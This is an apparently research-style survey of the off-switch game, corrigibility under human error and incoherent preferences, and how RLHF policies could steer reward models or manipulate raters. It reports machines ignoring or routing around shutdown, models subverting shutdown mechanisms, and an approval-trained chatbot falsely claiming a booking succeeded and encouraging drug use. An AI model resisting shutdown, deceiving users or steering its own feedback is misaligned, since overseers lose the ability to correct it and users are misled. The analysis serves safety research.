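The theorem's three main premises are that there is one fixed $u$, that the person knows it and chooses by it, and that the robot's beliefs are coherent and correct. Some smaller assumptions also matter. Asking must carry no penalty, since in the example a penalty above 1 would make the robot act without asking. The off switch must be the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

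### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Waiting is worth

$$0.8\times0.8\times10-0.2\times0.2\times5=6.2,$$

which is less than 7, so the robot stops asking. If its numbers are right, acting alone serves the person better on average. But the person can no longer rely on being able to stop it.

The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability $q$ that the action is good, its average value $g$ when good, its average loss $l$ when bad, and two error rates. If the person blocks a good action with probability $e_g$ and allows a bad one with probability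 $e_b$, waiting is worth

$$q(1-e_g)\,g-(1-q)\,e_b\,l.$$

In the example this comes to $8-8e_g-e_b$, so the rate of blocking good actions matters eight times as much as the rate of allowing bad ones. If both rates are equal, the robot asks only when they are below one in nine. It still defers to a person who never blocks a good action, even if they allow nearly every bad one. But it stops deferring to a person who never allows a bad action once they block more than one good action in eight. The robot is therefore quicker to bypass an overcautious person than a careless one, although the careless person's off switch offers much less protection.

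Learning also weakens deference, because feedback that teaches the robot what a person wants also removes its reason to consult them. If the person rejects 5% of good actions and approves 5% of bad ones, the robot stops asking once it is more than about 90% sure that the action is good. If both error rates are 1%, it stops at about 98%.

Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this and found that the robot deferred more but was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

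### Incoherent beliefs and wrong beliefs

The derivation uses the same probabilities to judge the action and to forecast the person's response. A rational person approves the action exactly when it is good, so the robot's probability of approval must equal its probability that the action is good, which is 0.8. Suppose the robot instead forecasts approval with a separate model and gets 0.65. It then values waiting at $0.65\times10=6.5$ and acts alone, even though it believes that the person never makes mistakes.

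Any forecast more than 10 percentage points too low would have the same effect in this example. Andrews and Sarkar found that language models' forecasts can disagree with one another by more than that. Everitt and Hutter's rule against tampering forbids this kind of mismatch.

Coherent beliefs can still be wrong, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how bad the results can be. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In one of Carey's games, a machine can take a safe course worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky course is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the value of the risky course as $2+52\theta$.

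The faulty machine believes the risky course is worth either 2 or 54. An instruction to shut down can only give it information about $\theta$, and it prefers the risky course whatever $\theta$ is, so it ignores the instruction. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than the person can gain from the other games, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result.

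Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. The person can now ask for the safe course and shut the machine down if it does something else, and this arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route. Carey also tries compensating the machine for shutting down, so it has no reason to resist. The machine then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button brings it a slight loss, but not if it brings a slight benefit, so whether compensation works depends on a trivial detail.

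This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. But people most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong. Carey's machine is uncertain about $\theta$ but treats the formula that contains the error as certain.

### When the person sees less than the machine

Even with a rational person and correct beliefs, a machine may do better by not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is in the legacy or the modern format. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

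| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user must decide based on the version alone. Running the code has an average value of −1 with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the user refuses in the first case and agrees in the second, for an overall average of 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user then knows that any question is about modern code, and the average rises to 1.75, the highest the pair can achieve.

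When the assistant always asks, the user's answers are wrong in two of the four cases, even though the user makes the best use of what they know. A learner that judged people only by results would estimate the user's error rate at 50% and conclude that their answers carry no information.

Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the person observes everything the machine observes. Between that case and the file example, giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting the two exchange short messages can each make the machine defer less.

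### What counts as a mistake

All these calculations treat a mistake as a choice that goes against $u$. When someone's choices conflict, we need a way to determine which ones are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine this.

A person can be described as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, so any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits the evidence. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because some planner would turn it into $\pi$. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

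This differs from the ordinary ambiguity of a single choice, which exists even when people are perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal for two different goals, seeing a person take it can't make the machine certain which goal is right. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the action is the only optimal one for the first goal but one of two optimal actions for the second. If a rational person chooses at random between equally good actions, seeing this one raises the first goal's probability only to 2/3. Choices in other situations may reveal which goal is right, but no situation can separate a person's values from their errors.

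The simplest explanation is not necessarily the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself. Each implies a different response in the off-switch game. The table assumes that the robot keeps its original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

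| Explanation of the person's choices | What a refusal shows | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| They always choose what they value | The action is bad | Waits, which is worth 8 |
| They always choose the opposite of what they value | The action is good | Acts, because waiting is worth −1 |
| Their choices have nothing to do with their values | Nothing | Acts, because the person's decision is as random as lightning |

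The sensible explanation, in which people have recognisable values and particular biases, is probably more complex because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. But even without this conjecture, a preference for simplicity can't rule out a version of the sensible explanation with both the values and the planner reversed.

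Armstrong gives a smaller example that closely resembles a framing effect. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. Perhaps the agent values the first button and the switch overrides that preference, or it values the second and the switch frees it to act on that preference, or the switch changes what it values.

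Suppose a person approves the robot's action under one description and refuses it under another. The action's value to the person, $u$, could be 10, in which case the refusal is a mistake, or −5, in which case the approval is. If the wording changes what the person values, neither answer is a mistake. The off-switch theorem then applies fully, but it does not protect someone whom the wording has misled.

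### Replies to the result

In his introduction to Armstrong's account of the theorem, Shah points out that the proof applies to one particular measure of simplicity. It doesn't clearly extend to the methods used in machine learning to favour simple models, although he suspects those methods would fail too.

Another reply is that many biases may be a sensible use of limited time and attention. A theory of how people limit their thinking could then supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and add that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's.

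The most natural objection is that people judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The hope is that a few such "normative assumptions" would let a machine infer the rest.

One modest possible assumption is that people choose correctly more than half the time. This rules out the second and third explanations in the table, but it conflicts with strong framing effects. If someone's values are fixed and they reliably give opposite answers under two wordings of a question, they can't be right more than half the time under both. A designer who still wants to assume fixed values must decide which wording to trust.

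In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong again objects to the assumptions that people know their own values and act on them with only simple noise. A commenter replied that these seem minor failings, since a machine can hardly be expected to work out what someone wants if that person can't. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the machine to work out what people want, but it is less convincing as a defence of the off-switch guarantee, which was meant to protect people when the machine hasn't done so.

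### Preferences that are incomplete

Some apparent mistakes come from forcing people to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who judges options by two criteria. Suppose one answer is better than another by 4 points on helpfulness and worse by 4 on safety. The person has no overall preference, but the labelling form requires one, so they weigh the criteria against each other. If the weight they give helpfulness varies around one half, their choice will change from day to day, even though their view of each criterion stays the same.

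A machine that assumes a person's choices follow a single score will treat these reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if it is also certain about the person's values, it will never defer to them. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did.

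When the person may say that two options are incomparable, part of the original guarantee holds again. If the person is rational, deferring is never dominated, meaning no alternative beats it by the model's standard for comparing options on several criteria. This does not guarantee that deferring is the best option. Where the criteria conflict, no option ranks first and the machine takes no action, which could itself be unsafe.

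Benavoli and colleagues also propose a separate rule for shutdown. The machine would first compare its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the value of its task only to break ties. Obedience would not depend on what the machine had inferred about anyone's values. They motivate this with experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These models were not built to play assistance games, so the experiments don't test the off-switch theorem. Benavoli and colleagues' guarantees assume that an AI system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they leave open whether it would.

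### Preferences that change

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the person's preferences change from round to round. The person sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only that action before choosing its own. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithms earn at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger percentage.

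The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn if preferences can react to what it does. The assistant also sees how much reward each round produced, which it never does in the original assistance game. It therefore doesn't have to infer from behaviour how well it has done, which avoids the problem of separating values from errors.

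*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models the case this guarantee leaves out, in which the same event can have different values under a person's present and later preferences. Suppose an action is worth −5 to someone now but would be worth +10 under the preferences it would give them. They would refuse it now but be glad of it afterwards. A robot that uses the later preferences will treat the refusal as a mistake and act, while one that uses the present preferences will stay off. The off-switch theorem doesn't settle which preferences count. Always using the old ones is also a problem, since *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences will suit them less and less as they and their society change.

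### What each guarantee requires

The table lists the main guarantees of reward learning and assistance games. Some require people's choices to be coherent, others require the machine's beliefs to be coherent, and several require both.

| Guarantee | Coherence it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model can rank answers as the majority does | Majority preferences contain no cycles | No set of scores agrees with every majority |
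| A value learner gains nothing by faking evidence (Everitt and Hutter) | The machine's forecasts of feedback match its beliefs about people's values | It can gain by producing misleading feedback |
| An unriggable learner can't change the average goal it expects to learn (Armstrong and colleagues) | Expected evidence is conserved under every policy | It may accept a loss under every candidate goal to get an easier one |
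| Waiting for a rational person is never worse than acting or stopping (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The person's choices follow one reward function, and the machine's forecasts of approval match its beliefs | Conflicting choices leave $u$ undefined, and mismatched forecasts can make the machine act alone |
| The machine waits for an error-prone person whenever that is worth more (Wängberg and colleagues) | The machine's error rates are correct, which requires a standard for what counts as an error | Behaviour can't supply the standard, so the machine may dismiss a valid refusal |
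| A machine with correct beliefs has reason to follow a shutdown instruction (Carey) | Coherent beliefs are not enough, because the true reward function must be among those it considers | It can ignore the instruction while remaining perfectly coherent |
| A machine can always defer to someone who sees everything it sees (Garber and colleagues) | Both reason coherently from the same probabilities | The person may misjudge the action even with full information |
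| Deferring to a rational person with several criteria is never dominated (Benavoli and colleagues) | The person is consistent on each criterion and may decline to compare | Forced choices look like errors, and a machine that is certain stops deferring |
| An assistant can learn to help someone whose preferences change (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | Preferences may change, but not in response to the assistant | The guarantee no longer holds |
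| A machine hard-coded to obey shutdown stops when told (Carey) | None | Incoherence doesn't affect it, but the machine may still avoid the button |

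## How inconsistent preferences could be exploited to change inferred values

A guarantee can fail without anything taking advantage of the failure. For inconsistent preferences to give a system a way to change what it learns, five things must be true together:

1. People's feedback is incoherent.
2. The learner misreads it, usually by treating the contradictions as noise around a fixed set of scores.
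3. The optimizer can affect which questions people answer, or how those questions reach them.
4. The learner could infer some other reward function that is easier to score well on.
5. Training rewards behaviour that brings this about.

Most of the evidence so far concerns people's feedback and how reward models misread it. People's comparisons are incoherent to some degree, although stable cycles are uncommon outside divided groups and specially built gambles. A reward model cannot represent a cycle. Whether an optimizer would have the access and incentive to exploit this is less settled. In the simplest case of exploitation, nobody gives a false answer or changes their mind.

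### Changing the result by choosing the questions

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer, A, B and C. People choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. A developer collects 400 comparisons of each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model. Each kind of answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one alternative and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall, and all three get the same score.

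Now suppose the developer collects 1,000 comparisons of A with B and only 100 of each other pair. People choose exactly as before. A wins 730 of its 1,100 comparisons, C wins 100 of its 200, and B wins 370 of its 1,100. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If C's score is 0 and A's is $a$, then B's is $-a$ by symmetry, and

$$10\,\sigma(2a)+\sigma(a)=10\times0.7+0.3,$$

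where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The solution is $a\approx0.36$. Moving the emphasis to another pair changes the winner:

| Pair that people compare ten times as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | +0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| C and A | −0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |

A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains why. Apart from a constant, the Bradley–Terry loss averages how far the model's prediction for each pair is from people's true choice probability, weighting each pair by how often people compare it. No scores can match all three preferences in a cycle, so the fit puts most of the error on the pairs with the least data. With comparisons concentrated on A and B, the model predicts that people choose A over B 67% of the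 time, only 3 points too low. It predicts 41% for both B over C and C over A, which is 29 points too low and gets the majority preference wrong in each case.

If a population's preferences fit the model, how often people are asked about each pair doesn't change the inferred scores, given enough data. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, and A over C 94% of the time. One set of scores matches all three rates, so the error for every pair is zero regardless of its weight. Asking about A and B ten times as often only makes the estimate of the gap between their scores more precise than the others. This holds only for pairs that people compare, which Pukdee and colleagues' result also requires.

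The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent what people want. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if it isn't, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers the policy generates, and even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. This problem would remain even if people's preferences were perfectly consistent.

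Changing how often people compare each pair can change the inferred ranking even without a cycle. In an earlier example, people chose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, and B over C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model ranks B first. If people compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores become 1.22 for A, 0.89 for B and 0 for C, so A ranks first. No mix of comparisons could put C first, because an answer that loses most of its comparisons with every rival wins less than half overall, whatever the mix.

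The size of the contradiction also limits the effect. With a 70% cycle, no mix of questions can raise an answer's score more than 0.85 above the average of the three, and approaching that limit requires almost never asking about one of the pairs. With a 52% cycle, the limit is 0.08. A cycle of that size would increase a reward model's loss by about 0.0012 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0013 that Xing measured in Chatbot Arena votes. But those votes compare whole models, and cycles among answers to a single prompt could be larger.

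### How a policy affects the questions

A policy can change how often each type of comparison is made without choosing the comparisons itself. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online procedure in which each round draws a new prompt, has the current policy write two answers, asks which is better and adds the result to the dataset. If the policy writes A-type and B-type answers about 48% of the time each and C-type answers about 5% of the time, people will compare A with B about ten times as often as they compare A with C or B with C.

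*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that when one policy writes both answers in a comparison, the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against that policy's output. If no Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, another policy that writes the same answers in different proportions will produce different scores.

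Once A has the highest score, ordinary training makes the policy write it more often. Suppose the policy now writes A 83% of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C. Most comparisons then involve A, which usually loses to C, and a fit to the new data gives C a score of +0.63, A 0 and B −0.63. A policy that follows the latest scores would move from A to C, then to B, then back to A. To keep A on top, the policy would have to keep writing B, the answer with the lowest score. If the developer keeps the old comparisons, as the online procedure does, the scores change more slowly, and steering them would take longer.

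Control over which answers are paired can matter even when each user is consistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values. They compare the average benefit RLHF delivers to users with the best average it could deliver without moving further from the starting model. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, the best average can exceed RLHF's by a factor that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with how decisively users choose. If the two answers are selected jointly, this factor has no upper limit. These worst cases are weak evidence about typical losses.

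### Agenda control in voting

Political scientists have long studied a similar power. In 1976, Richard McKelvey showed that when a legislature has a rich range of policies to choose from, whoever decides the order of the votes can exploit cycles in the majority's preferences to get any policy they like. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters:

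| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z, and the chair wants w. The chair proposes y against z, then x against y, then w against x. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and the legislature ends with w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

McKelvey's voters judge each proposal without thinking about what comes next. Later work suggested that voters who look ahead are safer. In this example, a chair who must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance can get only x from such voters. But Ali and colleagues show that a chair who picks each proposal after seeing the previous vote can still get w in three rounds. Voters accept y at the start because they foresee that accepting it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, and a majority prefers w to x. More generally,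 given enough rounds, the chair always gets their favourite policy if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. Research that Ali and colleagues cite finds that the chair has much less power when voting can continue indefinitely.

The result closest to reward learning is the single-person case in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020). The paper studies a chair who builds a ranking from pairwise votes and fills in the rest by transitivity. Curello and Sinander point out that the voters could instead be one leader with inconsistent judgment, and the chair a "crafty advisor". Suppose the leader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the advisor wants B to come first. The advisor first asks about A and C, and the leader picks C. The advisor then asks about B and C, and the leader picks B. Transitivity now puts B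 above A, so the ranking is B, C, A and the advisor never has to ask about A and B. The same method works whichever option the advisor favours, and the advisor doesn't need to know the leader's preferences beforehand.

A reward model also fills in missing comparisons by assuming that preferences are consistent. Labelers resemble McKelvey's voters because they judge one pair at a time and rarely know what the developer will infer from the whole set. But a proposal that loses a vote is eliminated, while a comparison between answers stays in the dataset, where later comparisons can outweigh it. The policy being trained therefore gains more influence from how often each kind of question is asked than from the order of the questions.

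In one respect, reward learning is easier to manipulate than a vote. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2008) explains that an option that beats every rival wins under any sequence of pairwise votes. A Bradley–Terry fit can rank such an option second, as in the example without a cycle. The paper also shows that when everyone's preferences are known, a computer can quickly work out which options a chair could make win, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

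The analogy is weakest on motive. A chair prefers one outcome and knows how the votes will produce it, but a policy in training may have no equivalent of that preference or knowledge.

### Choosing the wording or the order

Wording can change which option a learner ranks first even when there are only two options, where preferences can't form a cycle. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, 72% of people chose the certain option over a gamble when its description mentioned lives saved, and 22% did when it mentioned deaths. A learner that treated the two descriptions as the same option would score it 0.94 above the gamble if everyone saw the lives-saved wording, and 1.27 below if everyone saw the deaths wording. It would rank the certain option first as long as more than 56% of people saw the lives-saved wording.

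An RLHF policy controls the wording directly, since it writes the answers that people compare. The reward model may learn to score two wordings of the same outcome differently. The policy then gets more reward for using the favoured wording, even though the reward model's estimate of the outcome itself may not have changed. An assistant that asks a user which medical treatment they prefer, and then acts on the reply, is more vulnerable to wording effects. It chooses how to phrase the question, and if it records only the user's choice, the effect of the phrasing becomes part of its estimate of what the user wants.

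Order gives a policy less control in ordinary labelling. The labeler described earlier picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. A's score would be 1.39 higher than B's if A always came first, and 0.41 lower if it always came second. However, the labelling site sets the positions and can shuffle them, so the policy can't control them. But in a conversation, an assistant chooses what to ask first. It could use an effect like the one in the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore to change the answer to a close question, although question order doesn't always matter.

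### Changing the person

The remaining channel is a lasting change in what someone prefers. The learner may interpret the feedback correctly, because the person actually holds the new preference. The difficulty is deciding whether the old or the new preference should count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further exposure is worth +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

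Under the paper's definition, a system influences someone if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence when every best policy under it influences the person. The table compares eight objectives.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's reaction at each moment | It pays to create preferences that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
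| The person's judgment at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person's original preferences | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown, and can still change them |
| The preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still change them |
| Reactions at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the best policy is to do nothing, or close to it |
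| Only the immediate reaction | It can still use influence that works at once, and can do less |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Only what every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |

RLHF for language models most resembles the objective based on final judgment, because people rate answers after reading them. An answer that persuades the rater to approve of it therefore gets as much reward as one the rater would have approved of anyway.

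A system scored on a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to act in ways that change them, even though the change itself doesn't affect its score. The paper illustrates this with a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, which changes his preferences. It then keeps him writing poetry, which is worth −10 to him at every step.

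Retraining doesn't necessarily help. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a fresh set of labels will record that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Planning over a shorter period isn't a general solution either. It rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded only later. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, a long enough period makes influence worthwhile whenever the person's later preferences are easier to satisfy on average. But a system that plans only one step ahead will show clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason, though a longer period can create other kinds of influence even as it removes this one.

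The deeper problem is that the mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. The same numbers that describe Bob's conversion can also describe a change that most people would welcome. The paper concludes that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate.

One AI system can change the feedback that another learns from. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people with different preferences about which vaccines to produce, each with an AI assistant. One assistant can gain by poisoning the other person, so that the other assistant never learns what that person wants. Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and doesn't tailor the behaviour to what each person wants, a learner can't infer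 anything about their preferences from their behaviour. A learner that can't rule out such manipulation has the same problem even when no manipulation has happened.

### Whether another goal would score higher

In the cycle example, the optimizer does equally well whichever answer wins, because A, B and C can each reach +0.36. Adding the same number to every score would change nothing. Something else must favor one answer, such as the penalty that standard training applies when a policy drifts from its starting model. A policy that already writes mostly A incurs a smaller penalty if A wins.

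Once one answer is ahead, further training can exaggerate a small lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of RLHF. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original policy is weaker. If a policy starts with equal shares of A, B and C, and their scores are +0.36, −0.36 and 0, then with $\beta=1$ it writes A 46% of the time. With $\beta=10$, it writes A 97% of the time, although people still prefer C to A.

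Some methods favour reward functions that are easy to score well on. The online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* searches for scores that fit the comparisons and also let the best policy score highly. This optimism leads the learner to try answers it knows little about. Later comparisons can correct an overly generous guess if people's preferences are consistent. But if those preferences form a cycle, no set of scores is right, and the comparisons that would correct one guess may support another.

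### Whether training rewards steering

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, examine what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Let $J$ be the policy's expected score, $\theta$ the policy's parameters and $\phi^*$ the reward model's parameters after retraining. The full effect of a change in the policy is

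$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi^*}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the gain under the current reward model. The rest of the gradient is the gain from changing the next reward model, and standard algorithms leave it out. Ordinary iterative RLHF therefore gives a policy no direct reward for steering what the reward model learns.

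Gauthier and colleagues argue that adding the missing term makes training safer. Without it, the policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. A far-sighted policy avoids such answers because it accounts for the lower scores they would probably get after retraining. In a test with a small Llama model, excluding ties, a model judge preferred the far-sighted policy's answers to those of standard training 63% of the time when that policy had access to the true preferences. The figure was 55% when it had to estimate the reward model's errors.

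This explanation assumes that people have a fixed utility for the reward model to approach. If their preferences form a cycle, the foresight term that would otherwise correct errors could encourage the policy to select which questions people are asked. In its simplest form, the term gives an answer a bonus proportional to the true probability that people prefer it to its rival, minus the probability that the reward model predicts. When A, B and C are tied, the model predicts 50% for every pair, so writing A earns a bonus of 0.2 when the rival is B and a penalty of 0.2 when the rival is C. Gauthier and colleagues mostly have a fixed reference policy write the rival, which limits the trained policy's control over the pairing. If the trained policy writes both answers, as in the online procedure, looking ahead gives it a reason to pair A with B.

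Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an assistant for lasting influence on a user, even without an extra term in the objective or any retraining of the reward model. If the user rates a long conversation only at the end, training gives credit to everything the assistant did earlier, including anything that changed what the user would approve of.

### The strongest objections

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard RLHF pipeline, in which developers collect the labels before the policy trains. This closes all four channels, which is a decisive objection for a single training run. The result can still be biased, since a dataset with ten times as many comparisons of A and B will still put A first, but that bias is an accident of how someone collected the data.

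Another objection is that engineers, not the policy, choose the questions. They select the prompts, decide how to pair answers and can shuffle the order. This leaves the policy with almost no way to exploit order and much less influence over which questions are asked, but it still controls the wording of its answers. Engineers also have no obviously neutral mix of comparisons to aim for. Suppose B has two equivalent wordings, and people compare every pair of texts equally often. A now wins 57% of its comparisons, each version of B wins 50% and C wins 43%, so the three-way tie disappears. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce such near-duplicates, and that removing exact copies is much easier than recognising different texts that give the same answer.

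The most serious objection is that ordinary reward exploitation is easier. A policy gains immediately when it finds text that the reward model overrates, without waiting for retraining or relying on a contradiction in people's preferences. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* identifies this kind of over-optimisation as the main risk of learning rewards from preferences. The gain can also be much larger, since a 70% cycle can raise a score by at most 0.85, while a reward model's error on unfamiliar text has no such limit. As long as reward models have large errors, policies will probably learn to exploit those first. New labels can correct an overrated answer if people recognise that it is bad, but no number of honest labels can correct a cycle. Steering would therefore matter more in systems whose reward models had few ordinary errors.

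## Experiments on systems that influence the people who train them

An experiment can show that a system gains from human feedback without showing that it influenced the reward function learned from that feedback. The system may exploit an error, as when people approve an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. It may also change people's judgment, so that they sincerely believe or want something different. It changes the reward function to its advantage only if a learner then refits to the altered feedback and the refitted function gives the system more reward. Most experiments so far have shown only that systems exploit errors.

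### Learning how people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine could learn to steer people's choices using records of other people's choices. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's next move in a simple task. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to push the first network's choices in a particular direction. The adversary needed far more practice than real people could have given it, so it trained on the frozen network before it faced human players.

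In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy or a sad face after each choice. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so neither was better, but people chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time. The adversary mostly placed the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it. These tactics depended on how people in particular learn. A standard learning algorithm facing the same adversary chose the target square only 55% of the time.

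In a second task, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change the order of the 350 trials but not the number of each kind, and it had no information about the individual player. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was an investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each player's investment to pay back. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, also succeeded, so the same method can serve different goals.

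The adversary exploited lapses of attention when it rearranged the trials. The other two tasks come closer to changing people's judgment, since players formed a mistaken view of a square or a partner. No learner inferred a reward function from the choices in any of the tasks. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices between squares would have scored the target 0.85 above the other, equally good square, but the adversary would have gained nothing from that. The researchers also designed the adversary to manipulate people, so the study can't show whether training for approval would produce manipulation by itself.

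### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that question experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and trained it to get good ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held conversations, and they then trained it using the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

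The settings differ in how the chatbot gained:

- In one, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating on hearing about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, which exploits an error.
- In another, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to encourage it. The user already had the desire, so the chatbot exploited the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them.
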